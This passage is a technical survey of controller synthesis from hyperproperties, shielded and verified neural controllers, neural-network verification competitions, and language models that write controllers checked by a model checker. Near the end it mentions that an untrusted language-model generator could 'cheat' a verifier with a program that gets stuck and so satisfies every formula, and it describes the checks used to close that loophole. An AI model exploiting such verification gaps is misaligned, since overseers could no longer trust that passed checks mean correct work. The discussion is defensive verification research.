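Unlike LTL synthesis, synthesis from HyperLTL is not always decidable. Finkbeiner and colleagues proved that decidability depends on the quantifiers at the front of the formula.

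| Quantifiers | Example requirement | Is realizability decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| One "for all" | Any LTL property | Yes, in doubly exponential time |
| Only "there is" | Some trace ends in a successful transfer | Yes, with polynomial memory |
| "There is", then one "for all" | One trace has the same outputs as every other | Yes, in triply exponential time |
| Two or more "for all" | Observational determinism | Not in general |
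| "For all", then "there is" | Every trace has a mirror image | No, even with one quantifier of each kind |

The fourth row matters most for secrecy. The proof that no algorithm can handle all such formulas comes from distributed synthesis, the problem of finding programs for several processes that each read only some of the inputs. Suppose process 1 reads a and sets c, process 2 reads b and sets d, and together they must satisfy an LTL formula. Pnueli and Rosner showed in 1990 that distributed synthesis is undecidable, including for this arrangement.

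HyperLTL can describe the same two processes as a single controller that reads both a and b. All it needs is one extra requirement for each output. For c, the requirement is

∀π₁ ∀π₂. (a₁ ≠ a₂) R (c₁ = c₂)

On any two traces, c must stay the same at least until a differs, so c can depend only on a. A matching requirement means that d can depend only on b. Any controller that satisfies both requirements can be split into two separate processes, and any two suitable processes can be combined into such a controller. An algorithm that decided every formula with two "for all" quantifiers would therefore solve distributed synthesis, which no algorithm can do.

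Synthesis becomes undecidable because each process has information that the other lacks. It is decidable if the outputs can be ordered so that each may depend on at least the inputs available to the one before. Finkbeiner and colleagues call the corresponding formulas the linear fragment. Secrecy from a single observer can fit this fragment, because the public outputs may depend on the public inputs and all other outputs on every input. With two observers, the specification can fall outside the fragment if each is entitled to see something that the other is not.

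### Searching for controllers and for proofs that none exists

Finkbeiner and colleagues extended BoSy's bounded synthesis to formulas with only "for all" quantifiers in a tool called BoSyHyper. The tool applies self-composition to a controller that has yet to be found. For a formula about two traces, each node of the run graph combines two controller states with one automaton state, and the solver must find a single transition table that works for both copies. A controller with eight states gives 64 pairs of states, so the constraints grow much faster than for LTL.

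Like BoSy, the tool also searches for evidence that no controller exists. Suppose a specification requires the output to be the same on all traces and to repeat the input one step later. Two input sequences, one always on and one always off, show that no controller can satisfy it. After the first step, the controller must either produce different outputs on the two traces or fail to repeat one of the inputs.

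A fixed set of input sequences is not always enough to show that no controller exists. For example, no finite set refutes the requirement that the output eventually equals the input at the same step, because for any such set, some controller's output matches the input at least once on every sequence. But an environment that sees each output before choosing the input can violate the requirement by always sending the opposite. BoSyHyper combines the two ideas by looking for an environment strategy that plays several traces at once, observes the outputs on all of them, and forces a violation. An ordinary LTL synthesis procedure can find this strategy, with the environment in the role of the controller.

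Whichever search succeeds, the answer is correct. But since the problem is undecidable, there must be specifications on which both searches run forever.

### What the tool solved

Finkbeiner and colleagues tested BoSyHyper on 23 specifications, using a dual-core machine with 16 GB of memory. The table gives a selection. Where two numbers appear, the first is for Moore machines and the second for Mealy machines.

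| Specification | Result | States | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-client arbiter, LTL only | Controller found | 2 / 2 | 1.4 / 1.3 |
| The same, with symmetry | Unrealizable | – | 1.9 / 2.0 |
| Symmetry with a tie-break input | Controller found | 3 / 3 | 1.7 / 1.6 |
| Tie-break, no unrequested grants | Controller found | 9 / 5 | 1,802.7 / 5.2 |
| Bus: input never affects the data sent | Unrealizable | – | 75.2 / 69.6 |
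| Bus: input's influence eventually ends | Controller found | 8 / 8 | 24.1 / 33.9 |
| Encoder: 1 bit sent as 3, one may be faulty | Controller found | 4 / 1 | 151.7 / 1.7 |
| Dining cryptographers (Mealy only) | Controller found | 1 | 82.4 |

Symmetry means that the arbiter treats the two clients alike. If client 1 makes the same requests on one trace as client 2 does on another, they must receive the same grants. No arbiter can satisfy symmetry and mutual exclusion while also eventually granting every request. When both clients request at every step, their grants must be equal at every step, so mutual exclusion allows no grants at all, and both clients wait forever. An extra input that breaks ties resolves the conflict.

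The bus example is about information that stays in a system too long. Earlier verification work had found that an implementation of the common I2C bus protocol could retain input values forever. The stricter requirement, that an input value never affects the data, is unrealizable because a bus cannot send a value without such an effect. The weaker requirement, that the influence must end at some point, has a solution with eight states.

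In the dining cryptographers puzzle, three cryptographers have dinner, and either one of them or the US National Security Agency pays. They want to find out whether one of them paid without learning which one. Each pair shares a secret random bit. In the known solution, each cryptographer announces whether their two bits differ, except that a cryptographer who paid announces the opposite. The number of "differ" announcements is odd exactly when a cryptographer paid. Changing the payer to another cryptographer and flipping the bit those two share leaves every announcement the same, so an outsider cannot tell which of them paid. The specification states this requirement by comparing two traces. One state is enough because the protocol needs no memory.

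These are small controllers. The largest that BoSyHyper found has nine states and took half an hour. One encoder that needs 16 states as a Moore machine was still unsolved after an hour, but it needs only one state as a Mealy machine, which BoSyHyper found in 1.5 seconds. In *Controller Synthesis for Hyperproperties*, Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner (2021) conclude that bounded synthesis from hyperproperties does not seem to scale to large systems.

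### "For all" and "there is" as a game

Observational determinism is too strict for systems that use randomness. Suppose a controller flips a hidden coin at each step and turns o on exactly when the coin and the secret bit s differ. The output reveals nothing about s, since every output is possible with every secret. But two traces with equal public inputs can have different outputs, so the controller violates observational determinism.

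Generalised noninterference allows this controller. Writing h for the secret input, Coenen and colleagues give it as

∀π₁ ∀π₂ ∃π₃. G(h₁ = h₃) ∧ G(o₂ = o₃)

For any two traces, a third must combine the secret inputs of the first with the outputs of the second. An attacker who sees the outputs then cannot rule out any secret.

The standard algorithm for checking such a formula must construct the complement of the system's behaviour, which Coenen and colleagues call completely impractical for realistic systems. They instead use a game in which one player builds the "for all" traces step by step and the other responds by building the "there is" trace. If the second player has a winning strategy, the formula holds. In the coin example, the second player copies the secret from π₁ and picks the coin value that gives the output on π₂.

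A formula can also hold when the second player has no winning strategy. Consider ∀π₁ ∃π₂. (X a₁) ↔ a₂, for a system that can produce every sequence of a. For each π₁ there is a π₂ whose first value of a equals the second value of a on π₁. But, like the clairvoyant arbiter, the second player would have to choose that value before seeing the one it should match. Letting the second player see a fixed number of steps ahead reduces this difficulty, as does adding prophecy variables, which are extra inputs that predict the opponent's moves.

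An engineer who knows a winning strategy can supply it, and the model checker then only has to check a formula with "for all" quantifiers. Coenen and colleagues checked emission-control programs for cars this way, including one with hidden "doped" behaviour, in 2 to 160 seconds. Their formulas stated the intended property exactly, whereas earlier work had used hand-made approximations. If no strategy is supplied, a tool can synthesise one, but deciding whether one exists is 2EXPTIME-complete, as hard as LTL synthesis.

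Synthesising the system as well is harder, because the tool must search for the controller and the second player's strategy together, with separate bounds on the size of each and on the lookahead. An arbiter with three states and a symmetry requirement took 3.9 seconds, and adding the requirement that clients can always make progress raised this to 840 seconds. The tool ran out of time on the dining cryptographers problem, with a requirement that each cryptographer can plausibly deny having paid. When Coenen and colleagues supplied a finished protocol, the tool found the missing strategy in 1.2 seconds, so most of the time goes into finding the controller.

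Other tools handle the same class of formulas without using a game. *HyperLasso* introduces the first symbolic bounded model checker for "for all, there is" liveness properties of systems that never terminate. It consistently outperformed AutoHyper, the only earlier automatic tool for this class, on several complex bug-finding and synthesis problems.

### Controlling a given plant

Synthesis becomes decidable for all of HyperLTL if the engineer fixes the states in advance. Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner start from a plant, a finite-state model of the system to be controlled, in which some transitions are controllable and the rest belong to the environment. Synthesis deletes controllable transitions so that the remaining system satisfies the formula and every state keeps at least one outgoing transition. A plant with m controllable transitions can yield at most 2ᵐ such systems, and a model checker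 can examine each one.

The difficulty of synthesis depends on the formula's quantifiers and the shape of the plant. The table gives the complexity in terms of the plant's size, for a fixed formula. Problems in L and NL need only logarithmic memory, while those in PSPACE need polynomial memory. Each further level of EXPSPACE adds another exponential to the memory bound.

| Quantifiers | Tree-shaped plant | General plant |
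|---|---|---|
| Only "there is" | L-complete | NL-complete |
| One "for all", then "there is" | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more "for all" | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| k ≥ 2 changes between the two kinds | In NP | (k−1)-EXPSPACE-complete |

Secrecy properties such as observational determinism fall in the third row. Synthesis for them is NP-complete even on trees, because whether one branch may stay depends on which other branches stay. Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner prove this by translating 3-SAT into a plant. Each clause becomes a part of the tree that the controller cannot remove, with one branch for each way to make the clause true. The controller must keep at least one of these branches, but under the hyperproperty it cannot keep both a branch that makes a variable true and one that makes the same variable false. A correct pruning of the tree therefore solves the 3-SAT problem.

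The main example is a trusted third party for exchanging a message. The sender wants proof that the message arrived, and the receiver wants proof of who sent it. Neither should get their proof unless the other does too. A correct third party collects the message and the proof of origin from the sender, forwards only the message, waits for the receiver's proof of receipt, and then delivers both proofs. If it forwards the proof of origin too early, the receiver can keep it without sending a proof of receipt.

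The formula for this exchange also allows a solution in which the third party waits until the sender gives the message directly to the receiver, then hands out both proofs. A real third party could not do this, because it never sees that message. The controller can, because the plant's states record everything that has happened and it may base its choices on any of it. A second hyperproperty rules out this solution by requiring the third party to act the same on any two traces on which it has received the same messages.

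Because the states are fixed, a negative answer means only that no pruned version of this plant works. A controller with more memory might still succeed. Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2022), in *Smart Contract Synthesis Modulo Hyperproperties*, avoid having to design the plant by hand. They synthesise smart contracts, small programs that run auctions, elections and wallets on a blockchain. As Finkbeiner describes the approach, a tool first synthesises the most permissive controller for an ordinary safety specification, meaning the one that keeps every choice the specification allows. It then treats this controller as the plant and removes the transitions that violate the hyperproperty.

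### Deadlines, distributed systems and physical systems

HyperLTL cannot express some useful requirements, such as promptness, which requires an event to happen by the same deadline on all traces but doesn't specify the deadline. In *Realizing ω-regular Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2021) express promptness in a richer logic, HyperQPTL. The formula marks one point in time for all traces and requires the event to happen before it on each. Synthesis remains decidable for a fragment that includes promptness, and an extension of BoSy produced arbiters that meet such deadlines.

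Hyperproperties are also used to synthesise ordinary distributed systems. To build one process separately, an engineer has to assume that the other processes will pass on the information it needs. That assumption is a hyperproperty because it requires the process to be able to tell certain traces apart. *Information Flow Guided Synthesis (Full Version)* (2022) introduced this approach, but its practical method could handle only a finite amount of information. *Information Flow Guided Synthesis with Unbounded Communication* (2024) removed that limit and showed that standard synthesis from trace properties is enough to construct the processes themselves.

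Another way to avoid the full synthesis problem is to start from a program that almost works. Beutner, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Syntax-Guided Automated Program Repair for Hyperproperties*, repair infinite-state programs so that they satisfy a HyperLTL formula. Many patches would do this, including some that destroy useful behaviour, so their method looks for a series of repairs, each closer to the original program than the last.

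Signals in robots and other physical systems are real numbers, not bits. *Task and Motion Planning of Dynamic Systems using Hyperproperties* (2025) synthesises control inputs for such systems by proposing a candidate, searching for traces that refute it, and trying again, with one nested search for each change of quantifier. If there are infinitely many possible inputs, the search needs a cap on the number of attempts, so it can miss a solution that exists. *HypRL* (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to train policies to satisfy hyperproperties. Such a policy needs a separate check before anyone can rely on it to keep a secret.

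## Trained neural controllers that are verified or shielded afterwards

Training a policy requires the designer to specify less formally than synthesis does. A synthesis tool needs a formula for everything that matters. Training can pursue softer aims through a reward, so only the requirement that must never fail needs a formal statement. For a cruise control, that requirement is never hitting the car in front. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) lists passenger comfort, energy efficiency and the frequency of collision warnings among the softer aims. The specification gap remains, but the formal specification is much shorter.

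Trained networks are hard to verify because a crash depends on thousands of decisions, each of which alters the network's next input. A rule such as "brake if the gap is short" only relates one input to one output. Some verifiers analyse the loop between controller and environment for a fixed time, typically seconds, but a cruise control has to be safe however long the trip lasts.

An inductive invariant can show that a system stays safe for unlimited time. It is a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system cannot leave once inside. Checking the last condition only requires considering one step of the system.

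### A verified program as a shield

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, found existing network verifiers ineffective over unlimited time, so they verified something simpler than the network. In their running example, a network must keep a pendulum upright. The pendulum's state is its angle η and angular velocity ω. It starts within 20 degrees of upright, with ω in the same numerical range, and counts as fallen at 90 degrees.

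The method first looks for a short program that behaves roughly like the network. The user supplies a template, which for the pendulum is θ₁η + θ₂ω, with θ₁ and θ₂ unknown. The search starts with both at zero, runs the program in simulation and compares its actions with those the network would take in the same states. It then adjusts θ₁ and θ₂ to bring the program's actions closer to the network's, with a large penalty for every unsafe state. The search needs the network's outputs but not its weights. It found −12.05η − 5.87ω, which pushes back harder the further the pendulum leans and the faster it falls.

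Next, a solver looks for an invariant in the form of a polynomial E(η, ω). The polynomial must be positive in every unsafe state and zero or negative in every starting state, and it must never increase from one step to the next under the program. E therefore stays at or below zero throughout any run from a starting state, so the run never reaches an unsafe state.

If the solver finds no such polynomial, the tool restricts the starting states to a smaller region and tries again. Once it has a program and an invariant, it looks for a counterexample, meaning a starting state that no invariant covers yet, and repeats the search around it. For an oscillator with position x and velocity y, the first program was 0.39x − 1.41y. Its invariant left out the starting state x = 2.249, y = 2. The search around that state produced a second program, 0.88x − 2.34y, and together the two invariants covered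 all starting states. The final controller tests which invariant contains the current state and runs the matching program. The search may never finish, and failing to find an invariant does not prove that the system is unsafe.

A proof about the program does not apply to the network, which can act differently. Zhu and colleagues therefore run both. At each step, the shield uses a model of the system to predict where the network's action would lead. If the predicted state lies inside the invariant, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes the program's action, which is guaranteed to keep the system inside.

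They tested the method on 15 control tasks with 2 to 18 state variables. Each task had 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps, or five million decisions. The table gives a selection.

| Task | State variables | Failures without the shield | Shield interventions | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3.37% |
| Pendulum, 23-degree limit | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.65% |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% |
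| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 236 | 4.66% |
| Platoon of eight cars | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% |

The shields prevented every failure. On seven of the 15 tasks, the network never failed and the shield never intervened. On seven others, the shield replaced fewer than 0.04% of the network's decisions. On the oscillator, it replaced 1.9%, and about a quarter of those interventions were unnecessary. In the platoon, every intervention was necessary because the network often repeated an unsafe action immediately after a correction.

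A shield is also quicker to replace than a network. When Zhu and colleagues added an obstacle to the self-driving task, the old network failed 203 times. A new shield took 392 seconds to synthesise, whereas training a network of that size took at least 1,500 seconds. However, the new shield overrode about 2% of all decisions.

All these guarantees apply to a mathematical model of the system. Zhu and colleagues take the equations of motion, replace complicated terms with polynomials and advance time in steps of a hundredth of a second. The model can include disturbances within known bounds, such as the curvature of a road. If the real pendulum is heavier than the one in the model, the proof does not apply to it.

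### Cheaper shields

In this design, the shield must predict the next state and evaluate a polynomial, usually of degree four, at every step. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, replace both operations with a simple comparison. Their shield for a quadcopter computes a verified linear command, −0.48η − 1.29ω, and uses it only if the network's command differs from it by more than 0.59. An optimiser sets this threshold to keep unnecessary interventions rare.

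On eight control systems, these shields cut time overhead by a factor of 2.2 and memory overhead by a factor of 3.9 compared with the earlier method. They intervened 1.5 times less often and still corrected every unsafe command. An engineer can work out by hand when such a shield will act, although this does not explain the network's own choices.

Shields can also protect a system during training, when a policy tries many bad actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews techniques for shielding during and after training.

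### Proving the network itself safe

Teuber and colleagues prove that the network itself is safe, so no shield has to run. Their method, VerSAILLE, starts from a control envelope, a rule that defines which actions are permissible in each state. An expert or a tool proves that the envelope is safe for unlimited time. The proof is written in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that control physical processes described by differential equations. For some problems, including aircraft collision avoidance, the literature already contains such a proof.

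A simplified cruise control shows what an envelope contains. Suppose a car is p metres behind another and closing at v metres per second. It can brake at 5 m/s² and chooses a new acceleration a every second. Full braking is always permissible. Any other choice is permissible only if the car could still brake in time one second later:

(v + a)² / 10 < p − v − a/2

The left side is the distance the car would need to bring its closing speed to zero, and the right side is the gap it would have left. At a gap of 25 metres and a closing speed of 10 m/s, coasting (a = 0) would leave a gap of 15 metres when the car needs 10, so the envelope permits it. Accelerating at 2 m/s² would leave 14 metres when the car needs 14.4, so the envelope forbids it.

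VerSAILLE turns the envelope into a query for a network verifier, which checks whether the network chooses a forbidden action in any state inside the envelope's invariant. If no such state exists, the network takes only actions the envelope permits, and the envelope's proof for unlimited time also applies to the network. The verifier checks one decision at a time, without having to compute the car's trajectory.

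Such queries contain products like (v + a)², but the standard verifiers of the time accepted only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a second method, Mosaic, which encloses each curve between straight lines, divides the inputs into regions and passes linear queries to an existing verifier. The straight-line approximation can produce false counterexamples, so Mosaic checks every counterexample against the exact formula. In the aircraft case study, Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries, whereas simple rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion.

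That case study concerns networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 neurons. Teuber and colleagues analysed eight situations in which the intruding aircraft flies level, each with a different previous advisory. They left out the "clear of conflict" advisory.

The networks were safe in two situations, after "do not climb" and after "do not descend", and each proof took about 20 minutes. They were unsafe in the other six, with between 5,259 and 49,428 separate regions of counterexamples. In one example, the network advises the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then reverses the advice, which leads to a near-collision six seconds later. When the intruder also climbs or descends, counterexamples exist even for the two situations that were safe when it flew level.

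In a smaller case study on cruise control, the analysis took between 47 and 300 seconds, depending on the network and the approximation. In another, Teuber and colleagues trained a controller for an airship in gusty wind that performed very well on average. They discovered only through verification that unlikely gusts made it unsafe in large parts of the input space.

### How far network verification reaches

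Neural network verification has an annual competition, VNN-COMP. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 main benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks with 3,373 problems.

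The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It computes bounds on each layer's outputs from bounds on its inputs, and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too imprecise. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

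| Network | Parameters | Inputs the property covers | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier VGG16 | 138 million | Small changes to the pixels of one photograph | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Small changes to the pixels of one photograph | 178 of 200 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight variables | 186 of 186 |
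| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state within bounds, for 2 to 6 variables | 12 of 12 |

The number of parameters alone is a poor measure of progress, because a proof about VGG16 covers only tiny variations of a single picture, while the safety of a controller depends on every state it can reach. The certificates in the last row come closest to what a controller needs. Each is a network that marks states as safe, as Zhu's polynomial does, and the verifier checks that the marked states satisfy the constraints and that the system never leaves the marked states. The controller and the model of its environment are merged into the same network, so a standard verifier can handle the whole loop.

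Progress is easier to see on a fixed problem, such as verifying the ACAS Xu networks. When researchers first verified them, a single property took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems in under two minutes each.

The competition's new specification format also covers more kinds of property. It allows non-linear arithmetic, and α,β-CROWN solved all 50 problems in a non-linear cruise-control benchmark. The format can also refer to several runs of the same network, so it can express monotonicity, a simple hyperproperty which requires that raising an input never lowers the output. In the benchmark that tested monotonicity on ACAS Xu, all 50 properties were false.

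Verifiers can be wrong even when they report a proof. The competition's organisers can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no similar test for a claim that none exists. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, lost points for 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner had one such answer. Ladner and colleagues name as a longer-term goal proofs that a separate program can check. Rounding is another problem because many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, but the network runs in finite precision.

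### Training from a logical specification

Designers can also use a specification earlier, to train the policy. Rewards are difficult to design for long tasks, so specification-guided reinforcement learning derives them from a logical formula. ASSET's *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a project page from the University of Pennsylvania, gives the example of a robot that must never spill and must eventually have cooked the pasta, written in LTL as G ¬spill ∧ F cooked. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2026) presented the approach to a wider computing readership in a *Communications of the ACM* article of the same title.

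The formula makes the aim precise, but a policy trained to satisfy it can still violate it. A tutorial by Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) covers fundamental limits on learning tasks without a time limit and practical methods for tasks with one.

An example shows where such a limit comes from. Suppose a robot must stay safe forever and can choose between two routines. Routine A fails at each step with an unknown probability p. Routine B fails half the time at the first step and never afterwards. If p is zero, A never fails. If p is one in a billion, A is certain to fail eventually, so B is better. No fixed number of trials is enough to distinguish zero from every possible nonzero p. If the robot only has to stay safe for 1,000 steps, mistaking a p of one in a billion for zero hardly matters, because A's chance of failing is only about one in a million. Synthesis avoids the problem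 because its model of the environment includes whether p is zero, but whoever writes the model has to know the answer.

Much of the research on tasks with a time limit concerns how to divide them into subtasks. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (*Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, 2021) alternate between planning a route through subtasks and training policies for them. Learning can fail if a subtask is badly chosen, so Ambadkar and colleagues (*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, 2026) refine the specification automatically, with a guarantee that any run satisfying the new version also satisfies the original.

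### Looking at a policy's traces

If a policy is too large to verify, engineers can still estimate how often it fails. Deep statistical model checking runs the trained policy many times in a model and estimates the probability of an event such as a crash. The estimate improves slowly with more runs. After 1,000 runs without a crash, an engineer can be 95% confident only that the crash probability is below about 0.3%.

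TraceVis visualises such results. CPEC, a German research centre, describes it as an interactive tool for the Racetrack case study, in which a policy must steer a car around a track without hitting the walls. The user picks a starting position and velocity and sees how likely the car is to crash into each segment of wall. The tool also displays the policy's traces, together or one at a time.

The display supports two of the three parts of legibility. Someone who studies it can predict roughly what the policy will do from a given start and notice a stretch of wall where crashes cluster. But a trace shows only what the car did, so the person still has to guess why the policy turned too late.

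### The routes on the same tasks

The verified program of Zhu and colleagues can also control the system without the network, so their experiments allow a direct comparison between the program alone and the shielded network. On all 15 tasks, the program alone took longer to bring the system to a steady state. The difference was small for a motor (12.2 steps against 11.9) but large for the cart with the pole (1,913 against 681).

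When Zhu and colleagues limited the force on the pendulum, they could not train a safe linear program directly, despite many attempts. They found one quickly when they used a trained network as the oracle for the search.

| | Verified program alone | Network with shield | Network verified against an envelope | Network tested statistically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Slower on all 15 tasks | Close to the network's if interventions are rare | The network's own | The network's own |
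| Largest case above | 18 state variables | 18 state variables | 270 neurons | Limited by the cost of simulation |
| Guarantee | Safe for unlimited time | Safe for unlimited time | Safe for unlimited time, if the proof succeeds | An estimated failure probability |
| Environment model | Needed for the proof | Needed for the proof, and in Zhu's design at run time | Needed to prove the envelope | Needed as a simulator |

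A shielded network is usually the best choice for a physical system with a usable model, because it keeps most of the performance without requiring the network itself to be safe. Verifying the network against an envelope avoids the overhead of a shield, but a trained network may fail verification, as the aircraft networks show.

For an arbiter, the comparison favours synthesis. A shield could stop a trained arbiter from granting to both clients at once, because a single action breaks that rule. It could not enforce G(r → F g) this way, because the formula sets no deadline. The engineer would have to add a deadline or write a fallback that serves every client in turn, and that fallback would already be a correct arbiter. Reactive synthesis handles both requirements together, without training.

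## Language models that write controllers and a model checker that verifies them

A shielded or verified network still runs inside the system it controls. A trained model can instead write the controller as a short program that runs without the model. Only the program needs a proof, and if it has finitely many states, a model checker can provide one that covers all inputs, however long the program runs.

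*Natural Synthesis*, which Frederik Schmitt and colleagues at CISPA published in May 2026, applies this idea to the benchmarks of SYNTCOMP, the annual synthesis competition. It uses large reasoning models to write the controllers. These are language models that generate a long text of reasoning tokens before they answer.

### From a specification to a verified circuit

The input is a specification in TLSF, the competition's format. TLSF extends LTL with parameters and ranges, so one line can state a requirement for every client. One benchmark describes a completion detector for 27 clients. Each client reports that it has finished by turning on its own input, and the detector has a single output, allFinished. The output may come on only if every client has reported since the output last came on. If every client reports now or later, the output must come on now or later.

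The model writes its answer in Verilog, a standard language for describing hardware. The detector in the paper takes fewer than 20 lines. It has a 27-bit register that records which clients have reported, and once all of them have, it turns the output on and clears the register. A Mealy machine for the same controller would need at least 2²⁷ − 1 states, or about 134 million, because any correct detector has to remember exactly which clients have reported. Schmitt and colleagues regard the compact notation as a key part of their method because it leaves the model more room to work on the solution.

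The tool Yosys then translates the Verilog into gates, and the model checker nuXmv verifies the result against the specification, with a limit of ten minutes and 32 GB of memory. The method checks each guarantee separately, which makes verification easier and shows the language model which guarantee failed. If nuXmv finds a counterexample, the language model receives it with an instruction to repair the program. Schmitt and colleagues allowed up to two repair rounds.

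If the model classifies a specification as unrealizable, it writes a strategy for the environment, which reads the controller's outputs and sets its inputs. For the clairvoyant arbiter, G(g ↔ X r), the environment needs only one bit of memory to store whether the controller granted. At the next step, it sends a request if and only if the controller did not grant. nuXmv can verify that every resulting trace violates the formula, which proves that no controller exists.

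In the usual game for Mealy machines, the environment moves first, so its strategy must not react to a grant in the same step. The published prompt does not state this rule, so the results for unrealizable specifications are sound only if the check enforces it. Otherwise, an environment that always sends the opposite of the current grant would wrongly count as refuting G(r ↔ g), which a controller can satisfy by copying r to g.

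### Results on the competition benchmarks

Schmitt and colleagues removed all comments, names and descriptions from the 1,586 specifications so the models received no hints. They ran two models from early 2026 at their highest reasoning settings.

| Model | Solved without feedback | After one round of counterexamples | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |

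In the end, GPT-5.5 solved 92% of the benchmarks, 170 more than ltlsynt, the competition's winner. Its first 1,392 solutions were 640 controllers and 752 environment strategies, so it could handle both realisable and unrealisable specifications.

GPT-5.5 has a smaller lead over SemML 2.0, which Křetínský and colleagues had released a month earlier. SemML 2.0 decided realizability for 1,412 specifications, and GPT-5.5 needed feedback to exceed that number. The comparison is rough, because the time limits and hardware differed, and *Natural Synthesis* gives no circuit sizes.

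With feedback, both models solved about the same share of the specifications they had failed at first. GPT-5.5 solved 75 of 194 (39%), and Gemini solved 162 of 393 (41%). Part of this gain may come from the extra attempts rather than the counterexamples, since these models give different answers on different runs. The experiment did not test retries without feedback for comparison.

Reasoning made a much larger difference. With no reasoning tokens and no feedback, GPT-5.5 solved 123 specifications. It solved 911 with about 1,000 tokens per specification, 1,287 with about 3,500, and 1,392 with about 6,900. The gains shrank quickly, and the last doubling of the budget added only about 100 solutions.

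The benchmarks have been public for years, so the models may have seen some of them, or published solutions, during training. This makes the 92% a less reliable guide to how the method would do on a new specification. The individual proofs still hold, because a controller that passes the model checker is correct even if the language model memorised it.

### Why an earlier test found the opposite

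Two months earlier, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) had found in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* that symbolic tools did much better than language models. At best, GPT-5 solved 229 of the 433 specifications tested (53%), while the symbolic tool ltlsynt solved 396. The results table in *Natural Synthesis* understates GPT-5's success rate by listing the result as 229 out of 1,586, which would be 14%.

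| | Egolf and colleagues | *Natural Synthesis* |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 433, all realizable | 1,586, realizable or not |
| Model | GPT-5, medium reasoning | GPT-5.5, highest reasoning |
| Output language | AIGER, a list of gates, or SMV, the input language of nuXmv | Verilog |
| Attempts | One | Up to three, with counterexamples |
| Solved | 35% in AIGER, 53% in SMV | 92% |

Schmitt and colleagues attribute the difference to including unrealizable specifications, using Verilog, returning counterexamples and allowing more reasoning. Counterexamples and extra reasoning cannot account for most of it, because GPT-5.5 already solved 81% at medium reasoning without any feedback. GPT-5 also generated about 8,900 tokens per specification on average in the SMV test, more than GPT-5.5 used for reasoning at its highest setting. GPT-5 reached its token limit on 72 specifications, but solving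 all of these would have raised its score to only 70%.

The output language probably matters more. GPT-5 gave 145 answers with syntax errors when it had to write AIGER, compared with 51 when it wrote SMV. But GPT-5.5 is also a newer model, which the list of four changes omits, and neither experiment varied one factor at a time.

Egolf and colleagues also tested Qwen, an open model with 32 billion parameters, letting it retry each specification for up to ten minutes. It received no counterexamples and often repeated the same wrong answer. It solved only 50 specifications in SMV, one of which took 135 attempts. In three other kinds of program synthesis, GPT-5 roughly matched the best symbolic tools.

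The symbolic tool was also much faster. When it succeeded, ltlsynt took 4.6 seconds on average, whereas GPT-5 took 107 seconds on more powerful hardware. But the language models solved five specifications that ltlsynt did not. Egolf and colleagues therefore suggest running both kinds of tool in parallel.

### Correct by construction or verified after generation

The two kinds of tool differ most when the model checker cannot finish. In the experiments by Egolf and colleagues, nuXmv ran out of time on 42 of ltlsynt's circuits and on 41 of GPT-5's SMV programs. They counted the circuits as solved, because ltlsynt extracts each one from a winning strategy, but counted the programs as failures. A program written by a language model may be correct, but there is no guarantee of this until a model checker verifies it.

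Model checking therefore limits what the new method can do. It is far easier than synthesis in the worst case, but a significant share of the instances that Schmitt and colleagues left unsolved timed out during model checking. Some of those programs may well be correct, so GPT-5.5 wrote at least 1,467 correct programs.

With enough time and memory, ltlsynt always finds a controller or proves that none exists. But a language model can fail on every attempt, and we still wouldn't know whether the specification is realizable.

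A controller that passes verification, however, has the same guarantee as a synthesised controller that has passed the same check. That guarantee depends on the specification, the assumptions about the environment, and the correctness of Yosys and nuXmv, but it doesn't require trusting the language model, its training data or its reasoning. SemML already uses learning without making correctness depend on it, but *Natural Synthesis* has a trained model construct the whole controller.

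This changes the original choice between synthesis and training. The guarantee depends on which object is verified and against which specification. Unlike a trained policy, the language model can be any size without making verification harder, because it is no longer used once the controller starts.

Since the generator is untrusted, the verification must have no loopholes. An SMV program can describe a system that gets stuck. Such a system has no infinite traces, so it satisfies every LTL formula. Egolf and colleagues ran nuXmv with an option that rules out this form of "cheating". They also checked that each program was deterministic by using self-composition, which gives two copies of the program the same inputs and compares their states.

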